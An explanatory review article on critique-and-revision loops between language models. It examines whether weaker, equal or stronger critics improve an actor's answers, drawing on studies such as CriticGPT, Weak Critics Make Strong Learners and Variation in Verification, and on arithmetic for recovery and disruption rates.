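# Weaker, equal and stronger critics: how the capability gap between critic and actor affects the quality of revisions

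## Critics, actors and how the effect of a critique is measured

A language model, called the critic, can review another model's attempt at a task and write a critique, a comment on what is wrong with it. The model that made the attempt, called the actor, then revises it. Developers use this arrangement to improve essays, mathematical solutions and computer programs, and to steer agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searching the web or running code. The critic may be a small, cheap model, a copy of the actor, or a larger and more capable system. Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters. Some hold that a weak critic is enough, others that critics must improve as actors do, and a third group that the result depends mostly on how well the actor uses criticism.

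### The critique loop

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop of critique and revision using x for the task, y₀ for the first attempt, c for the critique and y₁ for the revision. The gain is S(y₁) − S(y₀), where S(y) is the score of y.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the task was to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king named Steve. The first answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft. Such an improvement does not by itself prove that the critique was responsible, because an actor may also improve its draft just by revisiting it. Careful experiments therefore include a second-pass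 control, in which the actor revises with no critique or with an uninformative one.

A critic can comment while an agent is still working. It reads the trajectory so far, which consists of the agent's actions and the observations they return. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied two simple ways to intervene. Under "rollback", the software undoes the agent's latest action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. Under "append", the action stands and the agent receives a warning that it may be heading for failure. The critic in this study only estimated the probability of failure, and the software intervened when the estimate passed 60%, at most three times in a run of up to 15 actions. Other critics write out what went wrong and what to try next.

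How to measure a critique's effect depends on when the actor receives it. If the actor revises a finished answer, researchers can compare the revision with the first attempt. But an agent that changes course partway through a task never completes its original trajectory, so researchers have to run the same tasks with and without the critic and compare the success rates.

### Training critics, and the origin of the question

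Any capable language model can act as a critic if the prompt asks for criticism. Developers can also train a model to be a critic, using methods that also apply to actors. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs, such as critiques that people have written. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one in each pair. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many studies train only the critic and keep the actor frozen, meaning its weights do not change during the experiment.

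The question arose because people who grade a model's work may miss its mistakes. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Larger models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small ones showed no improvement. Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of computer code, built on GPT-4. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and then rated competing critiques of it. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions served as the reward for training CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. On code with naturally occurring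 errors, people preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones in 63% of cases, although it invented bugs more often than people did. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that OpenAI was using daily by December 2025. This reviewer can read a whole code repository and run the code, and its comments led programmers to change their work in 52.7% of cases.

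### Weaker, equal and stronger critics

A critic is weaker than an actor if it succeeds less often when each attempts the same tasks alone. For example, if the actor solves 60 of 100 programming problems and the critic solves 40, the critic is weaker and the capability gap is 20 percentage points. A critic with about the same success rate as the actor is equal to it, and one with a higher rate is stronger. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. When k = 1, this is the plain success rate. These labels apply only to the tasks tested, since a model may be stronger than another at algebra and weaker at web research.

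This definition deliberately leaves out skill at criticism. If "strong critic" meant "a critic that writes useful critiques", the claim that strong critics help more would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

Many studies report only the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside a model, usually in billions ("8B"). Within one family of models trained in the same way, a higher count generally goes with higher capability, but the count is not a reliable way to compare models from different families. Saunders and colleagues ranked their five models by prediction error on the fine-tuning data, because the models had different training histories and ranking them by size would have been misleading. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, ranked models by the computation used to train them, which depends on the amount of data as well as on size. They asked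 models from 2023 and 2024 to pick out their own correct answers to mathematics problems. Llama-2 7B failed under nearly every method of checking, as did two Qwen models with one fourteenth as many parameters.

Specialised training further weakens the link between a model's ability at a task and its skill as a critic. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many planted bugs as their trained critic did. They call the extrapolation naive, and it covers only finding bugs, not having an actor repair them. Vasudev and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 and 14 billion parameters with identical settings, and the smaller one was better at telling runs that would fail from runs that would succeed. They attributed this to a narrow training set, which the larger models tended to overfit. Neither result shows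 a weak critic becoming a strong one in the sense used here, because practice at spotting errors need not make a model better at the task itself.

### The generator–verifier gap

A model that cannot solve a problem may still help, because checking is often easier than doing. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes many trials to fill in but can be checked quickly by anyone. In programming, checking code by reading it is tedious. Good test cases make the check immediate, but someone has to write them first. The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the distinction between recognition and recall in psychology, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science, which asks whether every solution that is easy to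 check is also easy to find.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a compact definition. A model writes several answers to a question and a verifier picks one. The gap is positive if the picked answer is right more often than a single answer would be. Song and colleagues generalise this to any generator f and any verifier g:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here J is the average score, and "reweighted by g" means that answers which g rates highly count for more. Suppose an actor writes ten answers and four are right. A verifier throws out five, and three of the remaining five are right. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points. If the verifier had thrown out five at random, the gap would have been zero on average. In the experiments, the gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator became more capable, which suggests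 that a fixed critic helps a better actor less.

Checking work is not always easier than producing it. Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) finds that three models each judged the steps in their own solutions accurately more often than they got the steps right. This takes little skill to achieve, though, since a model that approved every step would have equal rates of accurate judgments and correct steps. For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that the usual relation is reversing and that reliable checking has become the harder task.

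### From noticing a flaw to repairing it

A verifier only has to say whether an answer is right, or which of several is best. A critique loop needs more than that, and an example from McAleese and colleagues shows how much more. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if the file lies inside a folder called "/safedir". The answer checked whether the file's path starts with those characters, which would also let through a file in a folder named "/safedir-old". Four abilities come into play before the program is safe:

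- noticing that something is wrong with the answer;
- locating the fault in the line that compares the opening characters;
- saying what to do, which here means comparing the folders themselves with a more robust function;
- acting on the advice, by rewriting that line without breaking the rest.

The actor performs only the last step. The steps' success rates also multiply. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the loop would repair only about 41% of flawed answers.

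A model can have one of these abilities without the next. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers, then chose between them using either the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer had a flaw or a human's rating of how severe the flaws in its written critiques were. For summaries, the yes-or-no judgement picked better answers, and the difference did not shrink as models grew. The models could apparently detect problems that their written critiques left out. For addition and reading comprehension, the written critiques worked better. Locating a flaw can also be the obstacle. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs, and they warn that a real bug may be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain.

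Finding where a loop fails requires scoring its parts separately. Kim and colleagues use one automated judge to rate the critique without access to the revision, and another, with access to both, to rate adherence, meaning how fully the actor carried out what the critique asked. They measure the gain separately. If a highly rated critique produces no gain, low adherence suggests that the actor is at fault, while high adherence suggests that the advice was irrelevant or that the actor made something else worse in following it.

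### When a critic helps and when it harms

Critics also object to correct work, and an actor may spoil a good answer in response. For tasks that end in plain success or failure, Vasudev and colleagues keep the accounts with three numbers. The baseline failure rate p is the share of tasks that the actor fails without a critic. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with one. The disruption rate d is the share of the actor's original successes that become failures. Recoveries add p·r to the success rate and disruptions take away (1 − p)·d, so

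change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive only when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d / (r + d)

Below that failure rate, the critic does more harm than good.

Take an invented critic that rescues 30% of failures and ruins 10% of successes. Its threshold is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Two actors now attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | Weak actor | Strong actor |
|---|---|---|
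| Solved without the critic | 40 | 90 |
| Failed without the critic | 60 | 10 |
| Recoveries | 18 | 3 |
| Disruptions | 4 | 9 |
| Solved with the critic | 54 | 84 |
| Change | +14 | −6 |

The critic is equally accurate in both columns, but it harms the strong actor because that actor has few failures to fix and many successes to ruin. To break even with the strong actor, the critic would have to ruin no more than one success in thirty or fix nine of the ten failures.

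The example holds r and d fixed, but in practice they vary with the actor. A strong actor may ignore bad advice, which lowers d, and the tasks it still fails may be ones no critic can rescue, which lowers r. Rates measured on one actor therefore can't be assumed for another. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any pair of models, but the rates must be found by experiment. In one set of 100 question-answering tasks that Vasudev and colleagues ran with a small agent, the critic rescued 7 of 42 failures and ruined 11 of 58 successes.

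Chance also affects both rates, because most actors do not give the same answer every time. If an actor solves each task half the time, a second run with no critic will seem to recover half of its failures and lose half of its successes. The two effects cancel in the formula, but someone who looked at the recovery rate alone would mistake these chance recoveries for the effect of a critique.

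## The view that a weaker critic can improve a stronger actor

Some researchers argue that a critic can help an actor that outperforms it at a task, because criticism takes less ability than solving the task. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) make and test this argument in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. They address scalable oversight, the problem of how people or weak models can supervise systems that outperform them.

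### A direction in place of a solution

Most supervision methods rely on the supervisor for correct answers, preferences between answers or final verdicts, which a weak supervisor often gets wrong on hard tasks. Jin and colleagues argue that a critic can help without solving the task, finding every error or planning the repair, as long as its critique does not mislead. It can point out that the reasoning is incomplete, a condition is missing or a boundary case needs checking, and the actor has the knowledge to do the rest. For example, someone reading a proof they could not have written may still ask what happens when n is zero, and that question may be all the author needs to fix it.

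Part of this argument is simple logic: a remark can be true and relevant without containing the answer. Whether such remarks improve the work is an empirical matter, and it depends on four premises:

- the actor is able to solve the task, although its first attempt failed;
- the critic finds a sound direction often enough, even on tasks that it cannot do itself;
- a general direction is enough for the actor to find and repair the fault;
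- misleading critiques are rare, or the actor resists them.

Actors can often solve problems that they get wrong on a single attempt. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 competition problems with one attempt, but it solved 52 at least once in 16 attempts. A critic that doesn't know the solutions to the additional nine might still help the model solve some of them.

Weaker models also get some things right that stronger ones get wrong. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) formed 48 pairs from 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge, code and reasoning. On average, the weaker model in a pair solved 7.5% of the questions when the stronger one had failed them.

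A weak model's mistakes can help a stronger model. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected wrong answers from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and put up to five of them, with critiques, into the prompts of larger models from the same family. A 72-billion-parameter model averaged 59.2% on five mathematics tests with these examples and 56.3% with five correct worked examples. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, so the small models contributed only the errors. Wu and colleagues say the method works because models of one family fail in similar ways at every size. This similarity is also a reason to doubt that a small model would be a good critic of a larger one from its own family, since it may overlook the mistakes that the larger model tends to make.

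The condition that critiques must not mislead is hard to meet. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a question, showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. When the peers were all wrong instead of divided, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When the peers were all correct, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. The models differed greatly. With six wrong peers, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4%. The peers gave no reasons, and six peers who agree may influence a model more than one written critique does.

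A critic may do less damage if it comments on the reasoning without declaring the answer wrong. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that critiques of this kind overturned no correct answers from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2. The test covered only 20 correct answers per model, so the true rate of overturned answers could exceed 10%.

The result also depends on which model writes the final answer. Jin and colleagues have the actor write it, so the actor can ignore a bad critique. Zhang and Shrestha had the reviewer write it, and when the weaker model of a pair reviewed the stronger one, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average and significantly in 22 of the 48 pairs. In the worst case, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reviewed Qwen3-8B's code and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

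### The experiment with frozen actors

Jin and colleagues used the basic three-step loop, in which the strong model answers, the weak model criticises the answer and the strong model revises it. They ran up to 16 independent chains of these steps per question and kept the strong model frozen.

In one pair, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised Phi-4, with 14 billion. This pair took two tests. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, for example about length or format. In the other pair, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and both models reasoned at length before answering. The scores, in per cent, were:

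| Test | Actor alone, pass@1 | With critic, pass@1 | Actor alone, pass@16 | With critic, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
| AIME | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

The critics had no special training in criticism, unlike the small critics that other groups have built to advise coding agents. Jin and colleagues measured a critic's own ability only on AIME, where Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of the problems at pass@1, about 32 points below its actor. For the Phi pair, the only available indication of the capability gap is the difference in parameter counts. Both actors are far weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, so the results don't show whether a small critic could help one of those models.

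### How large the gains are

The AIME gain at pass@1 is two problems out of 60, which could easily be due to chance because the actor samples its answers. There was no gain at pass@2 or pass@4. On GPQA Diamond, the gain at pass@1 is about three questions out of 198.

The GPQA gain at pass@16 looks more impressive, at 13 questions, but pass@16 is a generous measure. If an actor has probability q of solving a particular problem on each attempt, then for that problem

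pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

An actor that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other averages 50% at both pass@1 and pass@16. An actor with a 50% chance of solving each problem also averages 50% at pass@1, but almost 100% at pass@16. An actor can therefore raise its pass@k by spreading its successes over more problems, even if it becomes less reliable on some of them. More varied answers don't always raise pass@k, because only the probability of a correct answer counts, as Rath (2026) points out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. Rath compared two trained models whose answers differed clearly in diversity and found that neither was consistently better at pass@8 or pass@32.

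Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Random guessing among four options scores 25% at pass@1, about 90% at pass@8 and 99% at pass@16. Phi-4's pass@16 scores on GPQA Diamond are below 99% both with and without the critic. A critique that only made the actor's answers more varied could raise pass@16 without making the actor better at science. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

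Someone also has to pick the right answer out of the 16, and scalable oversight deals with tasks where the supervisor may not be able to.

Jin and colleagues set out to learn whether critiques help more than extra attempts do. Their comparison at equal k does not quite answer this, because each chain with a critic makes the actor write two answers, the first attempt and the revision. Their scores can be rearranged so that the actor writes the same number of answers either way:

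| Answers written by the actor | GPQA Diamond: alone / with critic | IFEval: alone / with critic | AIME: alone / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12 / 51.99 | 67.99 / 72.11 | 81.67 / 75.00 |
| 4 | 74.75 / 66.67 | 72.33 / 79.71 | 81.67 / 81.67 |
| 8 | 81.31 / 77.27 | 75.53 / 84.64 | 83.33 / 81.67 |
| 16 | 83.84 / 86.36 | 77.82 / 88.05 | 86.67 / 85.00 |

This arrangement favours the actor working alone, since all of its answers count towards the score, while only the revisions count when there is a critic. Even so, the actor scores higher with the critic in every row on IFEval. On GPQA Diamond it does so only at 16 answers, and on AIME it never does. The critique loop therefore clearly beats extra attempts only on IFEval, where its 10.5-point gain at pass@1 doesn't depend on choosing among answers.

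### Best, random and worst critiques

To test whether the content of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues reused critiques that Phi-4-mini had already written. For each question, they chose one critique and gave it to the actor with each of its first attempts, including attempts the critic had never seen. The "best" critique came from a chain in which revision had turned a wrong answer right, and the "worst" from a chain in which revision had turned a right answer wrong. They picked the "random" critique regardless of outcome. Many questions may have had no chain of the required kind, in which case an ordinary critique would have had to serve as the best or worst.

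On GPQA Diamond, the actor's pass@16 score was 83.84% without a critic, 92.42% with the best critiques, 87.37% with random ones and 83.33% with the worst. At pass@4, both the random and the worst critiques lowered the actor's score. The effect of a critique therefore depends on its content, and a poor critique can be worse than none.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that a good critique offers guidance that carries over from one attempt to another, such as a warning about a common error. But they selected the best critiques by their results, and on a multiple-choice question, a critique that corrected a wrong answer may simply have named the right option. Such a critique would help with every attempt by giving the answer, not by offering guidance on how to reach it.

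The pattern differs on IFEval. At pass@1, the actor scored 61.61% alone, 68.29% with the worst critiques and 73.81% with the best. Even the worst critiques added 6.7 points, almost two-thirds of the 10.5 points that the actor gained from critiques of its own attempts. At pass@16, they added 10.2 points out of 12.9. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the act of revising. Jin and colleagues did not include a second-pass control, so they cannot separate this effect from that of the critiques' content.

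### Training the actor on critique-guided behaviour

Running a critic on every answer adds time and costs money. Jin and colleagues therefore trained the actor to behave without a critique as it would with one, a method they call on-policy critique distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher model, and "on-policy" means that the student writes the training text. Here the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has the critique in its prompt.

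The idea of building the benefit of feedback into a model's first attempt is slightly older. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) had already proposed it, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training on the student's own answers works much better than training on the teacher's. Jin and colleagues added the weak critic. Each round of their training has five steps:

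1. The actor writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak critic writes a critique of each answer.
3. The actor revises each answer in the light of its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.
5. The training program goes through the original answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). At each point it compares the actor's predictions for the next token with and without the critique in the prompt, and it adjusts the weights to bring the predictions without the critique closer to those with it.

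The updated actor then writes new answers, with new mistakes for the critic to comment on. With x for the task, y₀ for the original answer and c for the critique, training minimises the average over the kept examples of

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₀ up to t) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₀ up to t) )

Here π(· | …) is the actor's probabilities for the token at position t, given what it has read and written so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second and is zero when they are identical. The revised answer does not appear in the formula because its only use is in deciding which critiques to keep.

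For instruction following, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-mini as a critic on 2,500 examples, then used its critiques to train Phi-4 on another 2,500. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval, measured without the critic, rose from 61.60% to 68.69% by the end of training. This gain is about two-thirds of what the critic had added for the frozen actor.

For scientific reasoning, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 129 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set and tested the trained model on another 121. Average accuracy began at 38.22%, peaked at 42.67% in the sixth of ten rounds and finished at 39.26%. The final gain was about one point, and stopping at the peak would have required a separate set of questions to identify it. Pass@8 rose from 70.25% to 76.86%, but random guessing would have scored higher. They suggest that weak critiques give a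 noisier training signal for science questions than for instruction following because science questions demand several exact steps.

They report no comparison training run, such as one in which the actor learns from the weak model's own answers. The experiment therefore does not test their central claim that a weak model is more useful as a critic than as a source of answers.

Related experiments give some support to the premise that a capable model needs only a general direction. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, used a similar form of self-distillation for mathematics, with a hint in the teacher's prompt instead of a critique. For students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the best short hints, which named only a method, a way of framing the problem or its category, beat full solutions by 1.4 and 1.6 points. For a student of 1.7 billion parameters, the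 full solution worked best. However, the model that wrote the hints could see the solutions, which a weak critic cannot.

The teacher's extra text may not have to concern the problem at all. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different mathematics problem. Its students did about as well as or better than those whose teacher saw the matching solution, and Qwen3-8B did roughly ten points better. Zheng and Dou (2026), in *Shuffled OPSD*, found differences of at most 0.55 points between matching and unrelated examples at three model sizes. The choice of text still mattered, since worked physics problems made Ichihara and colleagues' students much worse at mathematics. Worked solutions are not critiques, so these results may not carry over to Jin and colleagues' method. Training an actor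 on critiques of answers to other questions would test whether they do.

### Known answers in the filter

The filter keeps a critique only when the revision it led to is correct, so applying it requires the correct answer. GPQA has an answer key, but the argument is motivated by tasks that the supervisor cannot solve or judge, and those tasks have no answer key.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 25 of 100 critiques point in a sound direction and that 80% of these lead to a correct revision. The other 75 are poor, but the actor still reaches a correct revision after 20% of them. Checking the revisions against the key then keeps 20 sound critiques and 15 poor ones, so 57% of the critiques used for training are sound, compared with 25% without the key.

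Checking only whether the revised answer is correct is also a loose test of a critique. If the first answer was already correct, a pointless comment passes as long as the actor keeps the answer correct. The check for relevance and usefulness is meant to catch such comments, but it needs its own competent judge.

These training results therefore show what a weak critic can do when combined with a reliable grader, which together provide much stronger supervision than a weak critic alone. A developer who has the correct answers could also train the actor without a critic, for instance by rewarding correct solutions, and the experiment does not show that adding the critic is better. A later method, in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), also depends on knowing which answers are wrong, because a teacher model writes a critique for each incorrect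 answer.

The results with frozen actors do not have this weakness. In the main comparison the actor received every critique, good or bad, and Jin and colleagues needed the correct answers only to score the revisions.

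## The view that a critic must be about as capable as the actor

Jin and colleagues' argument depends on a weak critic finding a sound direction on tasks that it cannot do itself. The opposing view is that on hard tasks it usually can't, because recognising an error often takes the same knowledge as avoiding it. As actors improve, their remaining errors also become subtler and better argued, so a critic that stays the same should help less and less. Critics would therefore have to improve along with actors.

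### Why finding an error can require the right answer

A reader can notice some errors without knowing the right answer, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic slip or a solution that stops before reaching a result. But if a solution handles four of five cases correctly and overlooks the fifth, every line before the total may be true. The reader has to think of the missing case to see that the total is wrong.

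A more capable actor contradicts itself less often, so overlooked cases and false assumptions make up a larger share of its errors. Suppose a weak actor makes 40 errors in 100 tasks, 30 of them visible in the text, while a strong actor makes 10 errors, 2 of them visible. A critic that catches only visible errors would find 75% of the weak actor's errors and 20% of the strong actor's.

The critic could instead solve the task itself and compare results. This works if its own solution is right. If its solution is wrong, the critic will object to correct answers, and even when it rejects a wrong answer, its critique may recommend a different wrong one.

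This argument depends on competence at the particular task rather than average competence. Zhang and Shrestha's weaker models solved some questions that their stronger partners failed, and on those questions a weaker critic would be more competent than the actor. The argument therefore doesn't strictly require the critic to equal the actor overall, but questions that only the weaker model can solve should become rarer as the capability gap widens.

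### How a model's own ability affects its verdicts

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models judge solutions to problems they can or cannot solve themselves. It used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all far weaker than the best models of December 2026. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in three domains: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning about short texts and science questions.

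Each model served as both generator and verifier. As a generator, it wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the share that were correct measured its ability. The average of this share across the models measured the problem's difficulty. As a verifier, it judged eight solutions per problem from every generator, half of them correct where possible. It had no answer key and reasoned in writing before giving its verdict.

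The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts and the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. A verifier that approves everything scores 0.5, as does one that guesses.

Over all problems together, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the verifier's own ability. The pattern changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty:

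| Problems | Average share of solutions correct | Balanced accuracy as the verifier's own ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Levels off at about 0.65 in mathematics; stays flat in the other two domains |
| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily (correlation above 0.9) |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once the verifier solves about 90% itself |

The medium problems fit the argument best, but the effect is modest. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of them and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, while a model that solved about 50% had roughly 0.70. The correlation can be high even when accuracy rises this little, because it measures how consistently the two rise together.

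On hard problems, more capable models were almost no better as verifiers. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models judge reliably only above some level of ability, which none reached on these problems. That is plausible, but testing it would require a verifier that can solve most of these problems.

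Being able to solve a problem was also not enough to judge solutions to it well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 0.1. A verifier that can solve a problem may still follow the reasoning in a well-written wrong solution and accept it.

The verifiers' written reasoning helps to explain the failures on hard problems. Verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution they were checking. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves one back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags match. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o rejected the solution because its own answer was 1/5. GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its rejections of correct solutions to hard problems. Harder problems consistently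 made verifiers reject more correct solutions but had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions the verifiers caught.

Comparing answers can make a verifier worse than chance, as happened on the hard problems in the reasoning domain. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because those give the same wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for chance.

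### Errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues also kept the verifier fixed and changed the generator. They compared wrong solutions only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so that the strong generators' errors did not come from a harder set of problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. In all three domains, nearly all verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions as the generator got stronger. Their acceptance rate for correct solutions, already high, rose slightly.

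Part of that drop may occur because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B have the same developer and may share blind spots. But a shared developer can't explain why the same trend appeared across four model families. The decline also appeared with two other verification prompts, with a 235-billion-parameter verifier, and with two verifiers that reasoned at length.

The wrong solutions are evidence for the cause proposed in the argument. Zhou and colleagues used another model to search 98,782 of them for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing answers, and these flaws were less common in solutions from stronger generators. One task was to find the probability that two primes, each chosen at random from the first six, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave the probability as 100%, a contradiction that Qwen2.5-72B detected.

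Zhou and colleagues tested how useful the verdicts were by having GPT-4o discard the solutions it judged wrong and measuring the accuracy of the rest. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, this filtering cut Gemma-2 27B's lead over Gemma-2 9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, closing 75.7% of the gap. Across all the problems in a domain, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of generators. Weak and middling generators gained most because they made many errors that GPT-4o could detect.

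Strong generators gained at most about 10 points in mathematics, and the gain changed little whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. This appears to contradict the idea that a better critic would increase the gain, but GPT-4o may not have been good enough to test it, because no model in the main comparison solved clearly more of the hard mathematics problems than Qwen3-32B, which was one of the generators.

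### From verdicts to revisions

These experiments measure judging, and no generator saw a verifier's comments or revised anything. The results carry over to critique only if the critic's comments don't help with errors it fails to notice, its false alarms make the actor more likely to spoil correct work, and any improvement in the actor's use of comments is too small to make up for the errors the critic misses.

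If these results hold, the consequences are large. Suppose that a critic flags 5% of correct answers, and that the actor repairs half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged correct ones. With the 68% detection rate that Qwen2.5-72B achieved on Llama-3.1-8B's errors, the recovery rate is 34% and the disruption rate 2.5%. By the formula d / (r + d), the critic then helps any actor that fails more than about 7% of its tasks. With its 17% detection rate on Qwen3-32B's errors, the recovery rate drops to 8.5% and the threshold rises to about 23%, even though the stronger actor fails less often.

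Jin and colleagues would dispute the first condition, since a critic may approve a flawed answer and still ask a question that leads the actor to the flaw. Verdict scores don't count that question. A critic may also reach a correct verdict for a false reason, and a critique has to include reasons. Verdict scores could therefore make a weak critic look either worse or better than it is. Experiments that pair critics of several sizes with one actor test revision more directly.

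### Recognising facts and recalling them

Factual knowledge is a partial exception to the rule that detection requires competence. *The Future of Facts* describes training eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to confirm the earlier facts longer than the ability to state them. A critic might therefore recognise a correct name or date that it could not have supplied.

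The same paper reports tests of commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, the researchers asked the model to supply the value, to judge the correct value and to judge an altered one. The gap here is simply accuracy at judging minus accuracy at recall. The approval bias is the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false ones rejected. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and small discrepancies come from rounding:

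| Model | Recall | Judging | Gap | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Approval bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 28 | 82 | 64 | 18 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 33 | 71 | 54 | 18 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 39 | 49 | 29 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 18 | 82 | 83 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 20 | 89 | 75 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 31 | 78 | 56 | 22 |

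Smaller models judge worse than larger ones, and the gap between judging and recall widens only because their recall falls even faster. A wider gap is therefore not a reason to prefer small critics. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, but its judgements are worse than chance. Its recall score of zero is also partly due to its tendency to decline to answer, whereas no model declined to judge.

The most important column for a critic is the share of false statements rejected. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rejected 56% of them, compared with 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bias towards approval was much stronger in the smaller Gemini models than in the larger ones, but it hardly changed with size in the GPT family, where even the largest model had it.

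Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium did not reliably help. GPT 5.4 mini rejected 43% of false statements at medium effort, down from 54% at low. Flash Lite's bias disappeared, but mostly because it accepted fewer true statements. The false statements were random alterations of the true values, so the results are probably a poor guide to how these models would treat a plausible mistake by a stronger actor.

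### Combining many weak judges

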